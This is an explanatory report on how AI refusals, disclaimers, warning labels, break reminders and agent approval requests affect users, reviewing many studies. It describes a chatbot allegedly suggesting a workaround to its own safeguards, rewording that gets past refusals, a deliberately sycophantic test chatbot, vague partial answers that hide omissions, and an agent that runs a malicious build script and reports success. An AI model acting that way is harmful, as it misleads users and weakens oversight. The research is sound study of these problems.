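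With o3, OpenAI had no separate button to hide, since stalkers use the same upload button as people who want help with a photographed tax form. Removing the model's ability to locate photos would be harder than switching off an image editor. The model recognises places from road signs, plants and buildings, and describing a street to a blind user requires the same knowledge. To keep those descriptions and prevent stalking, a developer has to distinguish between requests and decline some.

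## What a refusal tells the user

Every refusal is a signifier that gives the user some information about the system, but it is often ambiguous. Someone who reads "I can't help with that" learns that this request, in these words, did not work, and then has to guess whether to reword it, try another product or give up.

### Four meanings of "I can't"

Suppose a woman uploads an old wedding photograph and asks a chatbot to name the man beside the bride. She thinks he is her great-uncle. The chatbot replies, "I can't help with that," which could mean any of four things.

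| Meaning | What is true of the system | What would help her | What she may wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| It cannot do this | This deployment does not accept images | Describing the photograph in words | Questions about photographs are forbidden |
| It does not know | The model received the image but has no information about the man | Asking a relative | The chatbot cannot read photographs |
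| It is not allowed to | A rule forbids naming people from their faces | Asking what the man's uniform shows about the date | The model has no idea who he is |
| It suspects her | A filter mistook her for a stalker | Explaining that this is a family picture | A rule covers all family pictures |

The confusion is easy in English because "can't" covers both inability ("I can't swim") and prohibition ("I can't park here"). If she mistakes a rule for an inability, she underestimates the system. That may suit a maker that wants to keep a dangerous capability quiet, but it benefits no one when the task is harmless. If she mistakes an inability for a rule, she may argue with the chatbot about a task it can't do however she words the request. She may then get a fabricated answer, as some users of the Hugging Face chatbot did.

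Chatbots often give a reason when they refuse. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models with 200 harmful requests and sorted the refusals by stated reason. About 70 percent appealed to ethics or harm, 23 percent gave no reason, 6 percent cited the system's own rules and 1 percent cited an inability, which included missing knowledge. Because all the requests were harmful, the low figure for inability is weak evidence about everyday use.

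The reasons given for refusing depended heavily on the model. GPT-4o gave none in 92 percent of its refusals, while Claude Opus 4.6 appealed to ethics in 92 percent. Li and colleagues point out that citing an inability places responsibility on the system, citing a rule places it on the company, and citing ethics places the blame on what the user asked for. Apologies, which could soften that blame, appeared in more than 90 percent of refusals by OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 and in at most 4 percent by early 2026.

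Refusals can also convey suspicion while expressing concern. Some models answered violent requests by recommending mental health support, which implies that the user is ill or dangerous. Around 40 percent of refusals to requests about suicide and self-harm described the request as wrong, although clinical guidance recommends a non-judgemental attitude. Li and colleagues worry that this adds to the shame of people already in distress. Their study covers only what the models wrote, so they can only guess at the effect on users.

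### Flat refusals and vague answers

In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked people how different refusals felt. Each of the 480 participants used four chatbots and rated eight replies, giving 3,840 ratings in total. The questions looked harmless, and the researchers supplied a motive for each one. Someone asking for classic jokes might be a humorist compiling a coffee-table book, or might want material for offending people. Every participant played both well-meaning and ill-meaning roles.

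GPT-4o wrote the replies in advance. A *direct refusal* only declined, an *explanation* added a reason, and a *redirection* offered something related. *Partial compliance* gave general information without usable detail, and *full compliance* answered the question. The table shows the average ratings implied by the researchers' regression, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Reply | Satisfaction | Frustration | Transparency | Would use again |
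|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 5.5 | 2.3 | 5.4 | 5.5 |
| Partial compliance | 4.1 | 3.4 | 4.4 | 4.3 |
| Explanation | 2.8 | 4.6 | 4.3 | 3.3 |
| Redirection | 2.8 | 4.6 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| Direct refusal | 2.1 | 5.2 | 2.7 | 2.5 |

A direct refusal lowered satisfaction by 3.45 points compared with a full answer, while partial compliance lowered it by 1.41 points, less than half as much. Zheng and colleagues recommend partial compliance as the best way to refuse.

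Designers should be wary of this kind of reply, which the study defined as appearing cooperative while being deliberately vague, without disclosing that anything was left out. Participants rated it about as transparent as a refusal with reasons, but they could hardly penalize an omission they had not noticed. In practice, a cleaner who asks which products she must never mix and gets a pleasant paragraph about ventilation may believe she now knows what matters, whereas a flat refusal would at least have sent her to read the labels.

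The motive made almost no difference to the ratings overall. Zheng and colleagues also say that people in a malicious role reacted more negatively to refusals, but their analysis doesn't support this. Each participant received refusals either for all four malicious motives or for all four harmless ones. The motive and the type of reply therefore determined whether a refusal was justified, so the regression could not separate the effects of motive, reply type and justification. Adding the coefficients together avoids this problem, and shows that people with a malicious motive were about 0.7 points more satisfied with a direct refusal than people with a harmless motive. The two groups were equally satisfied with partial compliance. Perhaps a refusal seems fairer to someone who is pretending to have a malicious motive.

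The study's main weakness is that its participants were pretending. None of them wanted to offend anyone or lost anything when a chatbot declined. The questions were also mild enough that most of the refusals would have been mistakes in real use. The finding that motives hardly matter is therefore weak evidence of how a person with a real grudge reacts to a refusal, or what they type next.

### False answers and honest refusals

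The second meaning in the table, that the system does not know, has little to do with danger. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied such refusals with 599 US adults. Each person read 18 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance, each with a prepared reply that was a true answer, a false answer or a refusal.

One of the five groups got no refusals, two groups got two refusals each and two groups got four. In each pair, one group saw only a statement that the AI was unable to answer, and the other also saw a reason, either too little relevant information or conflicting information. In every group, half of the answers the AI did give were false.

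People were most satisfied with true answers, less with false ones and least with refusals. They preferred false answers to refusals even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones, by 0.82 points on a five-point scale. This is partly a result of the question, "How satisfied are you with the AI's answer?", since a refusal contains no answer to be satisfied with. But companies use ratings like these to train models, and Nahar and colleagues warn that such training could reward a model for guessing when it should admit ignorance.

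When two of the 18 replies were refusals, giving a reason raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91. When four were refusals, the rise from 1.24 to 1.41 was not statistically significant. Nahar and colleagues conclude that explanations cannot make up for refusing too often. Repetition could also explain the smaller rise, because people read the same two stock reasons twice each when there were four refusals, instead of once. A more specific reason each time might have worked better.

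Admitting ignorance on some questions did not make the AI system more credible when it answered others. Participants who saw it refuse rated its other answers as no more accurate, and the AI as no more confident in them, than participants who saw no refusals. They were right not to give it more credit, because half of the answers were false in every group and the refusals were not a sign of a more careful system. The experiment shows that people do not automatically trust a system more because it refuses, but it leaves open whether they would learn to trust one whose refusals replaced its worst answers.

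The refusals also did little harm to users' opinion of the system. Overall ratings, which covered competence, trust, usefulness and willingness to use it again, did not differ significantly among the five groups. But people with a strong *need for cognitive closure*, meaning a preference for definite answers over uncertainty, rated the system that never refused 0.41 points higher than the ones that did. They were also worse at telling true answers from false ones, so they may be among the users who most need refusals.

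Participants in the experiment couldn't rephrase a question or look anything up. Because the refusals concerned missing knowledge, the results don't show how people respond when a chatbot has the answer but withholds it because it is dangerous.

### Does a reason help people get around a refusal?

If people prefer explained refusals, a maker might decide to explain all of them. The objection is that an explanation marks the boundary of what the system will do:

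1. An explained refusal shows which feature of a request caused the system to decline it.
2. A user who knows that feature can change it and try again.
3. Some of these attempts will succeed where an uninformed one would have failed.
4. Some of the people making them want to do harm.
5. Therefore, explained refusals help misuse.

Defenders of explanations can reply with an argument about everyone else:

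1. Most people who meet a refusal want something legitimate.
2. Without a reason, they cannot tell whether to reword the request, add information or look elsewhere.
3. Many of them will stop using the system.
4. Therefore, unexplained refusals drive away legitimate users.

Researchers have barely tested either argument against users' behaviour. People certainly try again after a refusal. About two thirds of those who remembered one in Grosse and Ebert's survey had done so. But the survey relied on memory and did not separate explained refusals from unexplained ones. None of these studies compares how often a second attempt succeeds after each kind, and supporting the third premise of the objection would require that comparison. Li and colleagues say users' attempts to negotiate the boundary still need testing.

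Researchers have firmly established that rewording a refused request can work, because they can test this on a model without any users. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, describes two requests for the same technical details about setting off fireworks from a distance. OpenAI's o3 answered one in full and refused the other because its wording seemed more suspicious. The refusal, "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that," contained no explanation, but anyone who happened to try both versions would still have learned which wording the model accepted.

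The reply to the objection has slightly better evidence for its second premise. Some users of the Hugging Face chatbot were observed pasting in an article after it told them plainly that it could not open links, though this was a response to an inability rather than a rule. The claim that people leave rests only on ratings, and these conflict. Zheng and colleagues' participants rated their willingness to keep using a chatbot at 2.5 after a direct refusal and 3.3 after an explained one. In Nahar and colleagues' experiment, explanations made no significant difference to the overall rating, which included the intention to use the system again. Zheng and colleagues asked after every reply, while Nahar and colleagues asked once, after 18 replies that were mostly answers. Regular users probably decide whether to leave in conditions closer to the second study, which weakens the claim that a few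 bare refusals drive people away.

A company could test how explaining refusals affects users by giving a reason with a random half of its refusals. Its logs would show how many people in each group try again, how many get the forbidden material and how many have stopped using the product a month later. For dangerous subjects, it would have to use hired testers, since a successful attempt by a member of the public could do harm.

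The objection applies only to refusals based on a rule or on suspicion, since only these have a boundary worth hiding. Telling the woman that her chatbot does not accept images, or that it has no information about her great-uncle, would not help anyone get around a rule. Even a rule-based refusal such as "I don't name people from their faces" reveals little beyond the subject, which the user already knew. A reply that identified the exact phrase that set off a filter would reveal far more.

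How much an explanation helps a malicious user also depends on the consequences of a failed attempt. Suppose a user needs ten attempts to find a version of a request that works, or two with an explanation. If failed attempts have no consequences, the explanation saves a few minutes. If the company suspends an account after five flagged requests, the user succeeds only with the explanation. A company that watches for repeated attempts therefore has more reason to be guarded about its explanations than one that doesn't.

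### The lawsuit over Adam Raine's death

Besides giving a reason for refusing, a chatbot can state the circumstances in which it would answer. Such a reply shows the user another way to get the answer. One court case depends partly on an allegation that a chatbot did this.

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died by suicide, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. They alleged that ChatGPT urged their son to seek help but also gave him harmful information. According to The Shortcut's *OpenAI is being sued for wrongful death*, the parents said he learned to bypass the safeguards, and that the system told him it could provide information about suicide for a certain purpose. eWeek's *OpenAI Sued By Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* also reports that the chatbot itself suggested the workaround.

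OpenAI denied responsibility for the teenager's death in a court filing that November. The company said that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, and that his full chat history showed it had not caused his death (Claims Journal, 2025). It also argued that he had repeatedly bypassed its safety mechanisms, according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI says teen circumvented ChatGPT safeguards before suicide* (2025). The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming the teenager for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

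OpenAI submitted the transcripts under seal, so outsiders cannot check either account. If the parents are right about what the chatbot wrote, the case shows that a refusal can point someone towards an answer even if they were not trying to defeat a safeguard. It would still be a single case, and one in which the refusal stated an exception. A reply that explained why the subject was dangerous and offered a helpline, without mentioning any exception, would not have had the same effect. The hundred or so referrals also show that counting correct refusals is a poor way to judge a long conversation, because one reply of a different kind may matter more than all the others.

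A refusal can also lose its meaning when the model changes. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Told a 19-Year-Old How to Mix Drugs* describes another lawsuit over a young man's death, which alleges that ChatGPT refused his questions about drugs until OpenAI introduced GPT-4o in 2024, and answered such questions afterwards. A user could easily take the new answers as a sign that the subject had been safe all along. The chat window doesn't show whether an answer has replaced a refusal because the facts changed or because the company changed the model.

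### Judging the answer instead of the request

OpenAI moved away from flat refusals with GPT-5 in August 2025. It had previously trained models to comply or refuse based on the request. Yuan and colleagues argue that this works for openly malicious requests but fails for *dual-use* ones, where the same information could help a student or an attacker. Their alternative, *safe completion*, trains the model to judge whether its own answer would be dangerous.

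The training begins with examples of three kinds of response. The model answers harmless requests directly. For restricted subjects it gives general guidance without operational detail. When it cannot safely meet any part of a request, it declines, gives a brief reason and offers alternatives. In the next stage, other models score each response for safety, *s*, and helpfulness, *h*, both from 0 to 1. The reward is

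*r* = *h* × *s*.

In an invented example, a thorough but dangerous answer scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, so its reward is 0. A flat refusal scores 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, so its reward is 0.1. A general answer that leaves out the dangerous details scores 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, so its reward is 0.6. Training with this reward therefore favors the most helpful answer that is still safe.

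Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a smaller model that differed only in this part of their training, using about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. Safe completion made answers to dual-use prompts safer, made answers to malicious prompts slightly less safe, and left safety about the same elsewhere. Helpfulness on malicious prompts rose by more than a point on a four-point scale. Some of that gain comes from the scale, which gives a flat refusal the lowest score and a refusal with safety advice the second lowest.

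Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, judged 2,000 of the prompts. They rated 90 percent of the new version's answers as safe, compared with 87 percent of the old version's, and found the new version more helpful in 53 percent of comparisons and the old one in 30 percent. GPT-5 also did better than o3, though the two models differ in many other ways. Of GPT-5's unsafe answers about dangerous biology, 14.7 percent were rated moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7 percent of o3's. These are good results for the text the models produce, but the reviewers were reading other people's requests, so the study does not show whether users got what they needed or tried again.

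Safe completion weakens the case for keeping boundaries secret. If a model refuses requests based on their wording, a user who learns which wording triggers a refusal can avoid it. Knowing the boundary helps much less when the model instead checks whether the details in its answer are dangerous, because rewording the request does not make those details safer. GPT-5's reply to the fireworks request stated its boundary explicitly by listing the kinds of detail it would not give, then offered to draft a checklist of questions for a supplier. The protection still depends on how well the model judges danger, and intent still matters under the policy. A user who announces a plan to hurt someone should get a refusal even for general information that the model would give to others.

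The fireworks reply also differs from Zheng and colleagues' partial compliance because it states what it leaves out. OpenAI's definition of the middle kind of response in its training doesn't require this, so a model could learn to give a smooth general answer that the user mistakes for everything it knows. One sentence saying that the answer omits certain details would prevent this, though it would probably make users less satisfied. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a more conservative approach, which doesn't change which requests the model refuses but steers it to add explanations and constructive alternatives to its refusals. The user then at least knows that the system has declined.

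## Whether warnings and disclaimers change behaviour

Unlike a refusal, a warning still leaves the user with the answer, so it can only work if the user then acts more carefully.

### Four steps from a warning to an action

Suppose a traveller asks a chatbot whether she needs a visa to change planes in Toronto. The chatbot wrongly says no, and a disclaimer under the text box says that it can make mistakes. The disclaimer helps only if she notices it, understands it, believes it matters for this question, and acts on it, perhaps by checking the Canadian government's website. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) draws much the same steps from earlier research on warnings.

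The losses at each step multiply. In an invented example, 1,000 travellers get the wrong answer. Of these, 60 percent notice the line, 80 percent of those understand it, 30 percent of those think it applies to their visa question, and half of those check. That leaves

1,000 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 72 people.

If bigger type led 90 percent of readers to notice the disclaimer, the number who check the answer would rise to 108. If the disclaimer persuaded twice as many readers that it applies to their question, the number would rise to 144. Checking still helps only if the page they open is correct.

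Warnings also lose their effect through *habituation*, the weakening of a response to something that keeps recurring without consequence. People who live beside a railway, for example, stop hearing the trains. Users are likely to habituate in the same way to a disclaimer that appears under every answer when most answers are fine, and to requests for approval that nearly always turn out to be harmless.

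Users can also be right to ignore a disclaimer that appears under every answer and heed a warning that appears only under some. If a chatbot gets 20 of 100 answers wrong, a disclaimer under all 100 doesn't change the 20 percent chance that any particular answer is wrong. If a warning instead appeared under half of the wrong answers and a tenth of the right ones, it would appear 18 times, and 10 of those 18 answers, or 56 percent, would be wrong.

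Safety cues differ a good deal in when they appear.

| Cue | Example | When it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Standing disclaimer | "ChatGPT can make mistakes" near the text box | Always |
| Warning about one answer | A "low confidence" label, or red shading on doubtful words | When the system rates an answer, or part of it, as uncertain |
| Doubt within an answer | "I'm not sure, but it seems..." | When the model words its reply that way |
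| Timed reminder | A notice that the chatbot is not human, or a suggestion to take a break | After a set period of use |

### Standing disclaimers

*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* reports a randomised trial of ChatGPT's own disclaimer. For each of three patients, 186 fourth-year medical students chose between two diagnoses, then read feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, that argued for the one they had rejected. One group also saw a prominent warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that they should check important information. The paper reports that the warning failed to make students less willing to take the advice. Because the researchers had written every case to fit both diagnoses, the trial couldn't test whether the warning helped students tell bad advice from good.

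Disclaimers may fall short partly because they tell users what they already know. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025, and 70 percent said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Respondents also marked what they liked and disliked in some sample notices. The ratio of likes to dislikes was about 1.5 to one for "AI can make mistakes" and four to one for "Verify the results".

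Kelley and colleagues, who work for Google and the Ad Council Research Institute, advise companies to avoid vague, repeated warnings and to tell users how to check answers. That advice addresses the last of the four steps, and some respondents asked for this help. But the survey measured which wording people liked, and a popular notice may be no better than an unpopular one at getting people to open a second source. Three quarters of those who answered a question about checking said they did it at least sometimes. Some check only when an answer seems suspicious, so they won't catch a plausible mistake.

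In Todkar's experiment, 52 people read short passages of advice about finance, health or AI. A disclaimer appeared in small type at the end, in bold at the end, in a banner at the top, or not at all. Participants rated how much the disclaimer had influenced them on a scale from 1 to 5. Average ratings ranged from 3.12 with no disclaimer to 3.40 with the bold one, and the effect of position was not statistically significant.

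The 3.12 casts doubt on the measure, because people reported a moderate influence from a disclaimer that wasn't there. Todkar also sees signs of "banner blindness" because the top banner scored 3.11 for the passages about AI, but a gap of a hundredth of a point can't support that conclusion. Todkar sees signs of a paradox too, in which disclaimers make an AI system seem honest and so more trustworthy. This idea rests on a few written comments, including one from a respondent whose confidence rose because the system seemed aware of its limits, but it deserves a proper test.

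### Warning labels on a flattering chatbot

A much larger experiment concerned *sycophancy*, the tendency of AI systems to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, recruited people who had been through a dispute over something like leaving someone out or interfering in someone else's business. Each of the 2,610 participants in the final sample sent a chatbot eight messages about their own dispute. The chatbot was a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat whatever the user had done as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable".

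The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four versions of the screen. The control group saw no label. The other groups saw a banner that stayed above the chat throughout:

- The *basic* label said that the chatbot was AI, not human.
- The *sycophancy* label said that the chatbot was AI and added, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong."
- The *impact* label repeated the sycophancy label and added that this had been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being.

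Afterwards, participants rated the chatbot. They also rated how far they had been in the right, and whether they should apologise, make things better or change something about themselves. The researchers combined the last three answers into a score for willingness to repair the relationship.

The table gives each label's effect as Cohen's *d*, the difference between a group's average score and the control group's, divided by the standard deviation (how widely the scores vary). Brackets show 95 percent confidence intervals, the ranges of effects reasonably compatible with the data.

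| Outcome | Basic label | Sycophancy label | Impact label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | No significant change | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | No significant change | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | No significant change | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | No significant change | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that one was in the right | −0.05 (−0.15 to +0.06) | −0.08 (−0.19 to +0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to +0.02) |
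| Willingness to repair | +0.03 (−0.08 to +0.14) | +0.06 (−0.05 to +0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to +0.09) |

The two stronger labels slightly lowered people's opinion of the chatbot. The largest effect in the table, −0.18, means that a randomly chosen person who had seen the label would trust the chatbot less than a randomly chosen person from the control group about 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the label had no effect. No label significantly changed how much people thought they were in the right or how willing they were to make amends.

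Before collecting data, Ibrahim and colleagues registered 0.15 as the smallest effect they would care about and set a rule for the last two rows. A label would count as working if its interval excluded zero on the helpful side, and as having no meaningful effect if the helpful end of its interval fell short of 0.15. No label worked by this rule, but only two of the six results clearly count as "no meaningful effect": the basic and impact labels' effects on willingness to repair. The basic label's effect on people's belief that they were in the right is borderline, at least in the rounded figures. The other three intervals extend past 0.15, so those results are inconclusive. For instance, the sycophancy label might have made people a little less sure of themselves.

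The evidence that perceptions of the chatbot shifted while its influence didn't is therefore weaker than the paper's title suggests. The impact label's effect on trust in the chatbot's performance (−0.11) counts as a shift, while its nearly identical effect on people's belief that they were in the right (−0.09) counts as none. The evidence is stronger for willingness to repair, since the impact label lowered opinions of the chatbot but made people no readier to apologise.

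Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people can distrust a flattering chatbot and still be influenced by it because a label affects their considered opinion of the chatbot, whereas flattery may work by making them feel understood. Neither of the stronger labels reduced that feeling. They cite earlier research in which flattery still influenced people who recognised it as insincere. Another possibility is that people accept the warning but think it applies to others, which would be a failure at the third of the four steps. The experiment did not test these explanations against one another.

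The study also couldn't show whether a label helps people reject reassurance specifically when it is wrong. The chatbot sided with every participant, including those who had behaved well, and a label that shook their confidence would have done harm. The researchers recorded participants' intentions a few minutes after a chat, not whether anyone later apologised.

### Cues that did change reliance

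Other experiments used questions with known answers, so they can show whether a cue made people more discerning or merely more wary. Wary users accept fewer answers of every kind, while discerning users accept fewer wrong answers but still accept the right ones, which widens the gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers.

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, asked 404 people eight hard yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was wrong half the time. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, asked 400 people to answer two logic questions from the US law school entrance test and to estimate the contents of jars of chickpeas and jellybeans from photographs. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people medical questions with different displays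 of the model's uncertainty.

| Study | Cue | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | None | 88.5% | 67.0% | 21.5 points |
| | "I'm not sure, but..." on half the answers | 90.2% | 52.2% | 38.0 |
| | "It's not clear, but..." on half the answers | 88.7% | 59.9% | 28.8 |
| Bo and colleagues, logic questions | None | 66% | 56% | 10 |
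| | Disclaimer after every answer | 71% | 44% | 27 |
| | Highlighting of uncertain words | 52% | 38% | 14 |
| Villavicencio and colleagues | None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 31.0 |
| | One uncertainty score for the whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 21.5 |
| | A score for each step of the reasoning | 82.0% | 51.9% | 30.1 |
| | Highlighting of uncertain words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 31.3 |

The rows can be compared only within the same study. Bo and colleagues, for instance, counted only cases in which the participant's first answer differed from the AI's.

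**First-person doubt** worked best. People who saw "I'm not sure, but..." on half of the AI's answers accepted far fewer wrong answers and no fewer right ones. Their overall accuracy was 72.8 percent, compared with 63.9 percent for people who saw the same answers with no expression of doubt. The impersonal version, "It's not clear, but...", had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

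The researchers had attached the doubt to a random half of the answers, so it didn't indicate which ones were wrong. If it made people more discerning, it must have changed how they worked. Participants in the first-person group reported doing their own internet search for 34 percent of the answers that expressed doubt and 23 percent of the others. "I'm not sure" seems to have prompted them to look elsewhere, which exposed some of the errors.

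Within the first-person group, people got the question right 52.0 percent of the time when the AI's answer was wrong and expressed doubt, compared with 43.6 percent when it was wrong and expressed none. When the AI's answer was right, doubt lowered their accuracy from 92.9 to 89.2 percent. The gain is bigger than the loss, but the loss would occur more often because most chatbots are right more than half the time. If a chatbot that is right on 80 questions in 100 expressed doubt on every answer, people would make about three more wrong decisions and avoid fewer than two. Expressing doubt therefore helps overall only if the model does so mainly when it is likely to be wrong.

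*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that models systematically failed to represent their own uncertainty, so people relied on wrong answers. Companies also have a reason to hesitate before making models express doubt, since people who saw first-person doubt were less inclined to use the system in future (2.91 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.25). Kim and colleagues collected their answers from Microsoft's Copilot in 2023. They had not planned in advance to analyse right and wrong answers separately, so that analysis was exploratory.

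The disclaimer in Bo and colleagues' experiment had the best result of any standing notice. It told people, "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem", and explained that the AI might not know their full situation. On the logic questions, people who saw it accepted fewer wrong answers and slightly more right ones. It was written in the first person and placed at the end of the advice, where readers could hardly miss it. That may explain why it worked better than the warning the medical students saw, though the tasks also differed.

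The evidence for this benefit is fragile. Each person answered only two logic questions, and the improvement in discernment just passed the usual threshold for significance (*p* = 0.04) in an experiment that made many comparisons. The same disclaimer did not significantly improve discernment with the jars. The session took about ten minutes, so the disclaimer was still new when it ended. Bo and colleagues expect a fixed notice to lose its effect with repetition. They think it may suit new users and short encounters, such as students' occasional use of a tutoring chatbot, and suggest that other products show a disclaimer only where errors are common.

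Highlighting is meant to place the warning on the part of an answer that may be wrong. In Bo and colleagues' experiment, it mostly made people more wary. On the logic questions, they accepted fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones. In the jar task, the share who fully adopted a helpful estimate fell from 47 to 30 percent, while the share for an unhelpful estimate fell from 32 to 23 percent.

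Villavicencio and colleagues found nearly the opposite. Shading individual words made people agree with the AI more, by about six percentage points whether its answer was right or wrong, so they became no better or worse at telling the two apart. When only a few words are red, readers may assume that the rest of the answer has been checked and found correct. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for scoring the uncertainty of particular passages, warns of this inference. It adds that uncertainty scores based on how far a model's repeated answers agree are lowest for errors that the model repeats every time. If an interface used such scores, those errors would be among the passages left unshaded.

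The display that scored each step of the reasoning did not change agreement, but it discouraged checking. Participants who saw it opened a link for 32 percent of the questions, compared with 56 percent for participants who saw no uncertainty information, and they also searched the web less. Some evidently relied on the scores instead of looking things up. No display improved accuracy. The three displays also calculated uncertainty differently, so the study can't show that the level of detail alone made the difference. With 48 people in each group, it could also have missed modest effects.

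Highlighting contradictions may be more promising. In the 2025 experiment with the imaginary model Theta, people accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. Kim and colleagues propose that software could detect and highlight such contradictions. Two population figures that don't fit together give the reader something to check, unlike a word marked in red. Highlighting contradictions would not help with a wrong answer that is consistent.

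The largest test was of **confidence labels**, but it measured only opinions. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) showed each of 5,151 people a screenshot of one chatbot answer about snake plant care, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Half of the answers were wrong, and the wrong answer about the drug gave five times the usual starting dose. Some participants saw high or low confidence expressed as a label, a percentage or a sentence.

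People rated answers labelled as high confidence slightly more accurate than those labelled as low confidence, 3.77 compared with 3.62 on a five-point scale. Ratings of right and wrong answers differed by almost exactly the same amount, so the label affected ratings about as much as correctness did. The label had an equal effect on right and wrong answers, as one would expect if people trust the label. Labels would then help when they match the accuracy of the answer and mislead when they don't, though either effect would be small.

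People may also interpret the label differently. In eight interviews before the experiment, Warren and colleagues found that some people took 85 percent confidence as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was right, and others as the share that came from the source. One believed that a very confident system had already double-checked, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that." Someone who reads the number that way has noticed the cue and acted on it but failed at the second step, understanding it.

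### Reminders that the chatbot is not a person

Timed reminders mostly address a different worry, that people will grow too attached to a chatbot or talk to it for too long. WUWM (2026), a Milwaukee radio station, reports that New York and California are among the states asking companies to add reminders that chatbots are not real. Both states' laws cover companion chatbots, which people use for something like friendship. New York's law, as passed in 2025, requires companies to tell users that they are not communicating with a human, both at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours while it continues. California's Senate Bill 243, from the same year, requires a reminder at least every three hours for users the company knows to be minors. The reminder must say that the chatbot is not human and suggest a break.

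The closest experimental evidence on the first kind of message comes from Ibrahim and colleagues, whose basic label had no detectable effect on anything they measured. Their participants were adults who had a short chat about one dispute, with the label always on screen. A notice that interrupts a 15-year-old after three hours might have more effect because it is harder to miss, or less because the teenager may not want to stop by then.

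Linnea Laestadius, who studies public health, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media, argue that such reminders may fail or do harm. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises their opinion paper of February 2026. They argue that reminders may fail because people who choose to talk to a chatbot already know what it is. In terms of the four steps, these users notice and understand the reminder, but it gives them no new reason to act.

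The two researchers argue that reminders could harm people who turn to a chatbot because they are lonely. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say* explains that a reminder could deepen their distress by pointing out that their source of comfort is not human. Campos-Castillo also mentions a young person who died by suicide after writing about wanting to join the chatbot in its reality. One case cannot show that a reminder contributed to the death, and the paper makes an argument but reports no experiment of its own. The researchers accept that reminders may be useful in some settings and are probably less risky in less emotional conversations. They want research on how to word and time reminders and, according to Michigan State University (2026), on how reminders affect emotional dependence.

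The argument that users already know applies less well to someone who believes the chatbot is conscious or in love with them. The reminder contradicts that person's belief, but it is unclear whether it would weaken the belief or only upset them. A law that requires the same reminder at the same interval for everyone treats these users the same way as the lonely ones, or a student who has spent three hours on a role-playing game.

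A suggestion to take a break has an advantage over a statement about what the chatbot is, because the user can act on it at once by closing the app. But a reminder shown every three hours appears only in very long conversations. If the company counted each conversation separately, a boy who chats for 50 minutes before school and two hours at night would never see it.

Companies could test whether break reminders work by randomly varying the interval between them within legal limits, for example every hour for some users and every three hours for others. They could then use their logs to count how many people stop within ten minutes of a reminder and how many return within the hour. They would also have to ask users how they felt, because a reminder that ended a conversation would look like a success in the logs even if it left a lonely person feeling worse.

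## Approval requests for AI agents

An *AI agent* carries out a task by choosing and taking a series of actions with tools. An *approval request* holds up one of those actions until the user allows or rejects it. An agent's text box looks the same as a chatbot's, but if someone types "sort out my downloads folder", a chatbot replies with advice, while an agent starts moving and deleting files. The screen rarely lists the agent's tools, so the user may not know that it can delete files until it asks to or, if it doesn't have to ask, until a file is missing.

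An approval request is a signifier as well as a safety cue. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 agent products as of April 2026. Fifteen asked for approval while the agent worked, 16 let users limit where it could act, and 14 let them write rules for it. A request protects users only if it gives them enough information to decide and they think before answering.

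### What one request shows and authorises

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to get a downloaded project running, and someone has planted malicious code in one of the project's components. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, describe what can happen next. (Programmers call running an agent without approval requests "YOLO mode", after "you only live once".)

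1. The model chooses a build command, which turns source code into a working program. The application pauses and shows the command, two words that the programmer has typed many times before.
2. The programmer clicks "allow". This authorises everything the command sets off, with the same access to files that the programmer has.
3. The build runs a script that came with the malicious component. The script reads the programmer's private login key and alters a settings file.
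4. The application passes the command's text output to the model. The output doesn't mention the key, so the agent reports a successful build and the programmer sees nothing wrong.

Reading the request more carefully would not have helped, because the danger was in a file that the request did not show.

Approving a request can also authorise more than the task needs. In another example from Zhong and colleagues, a user asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to replace one word in one file. Codex asked to run a dense script that checked for the file, made the change and searched for the result. One option was to stop asking about the script's editing command, which would have approved any later edit made with that command.

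### 290 reports of damaged files

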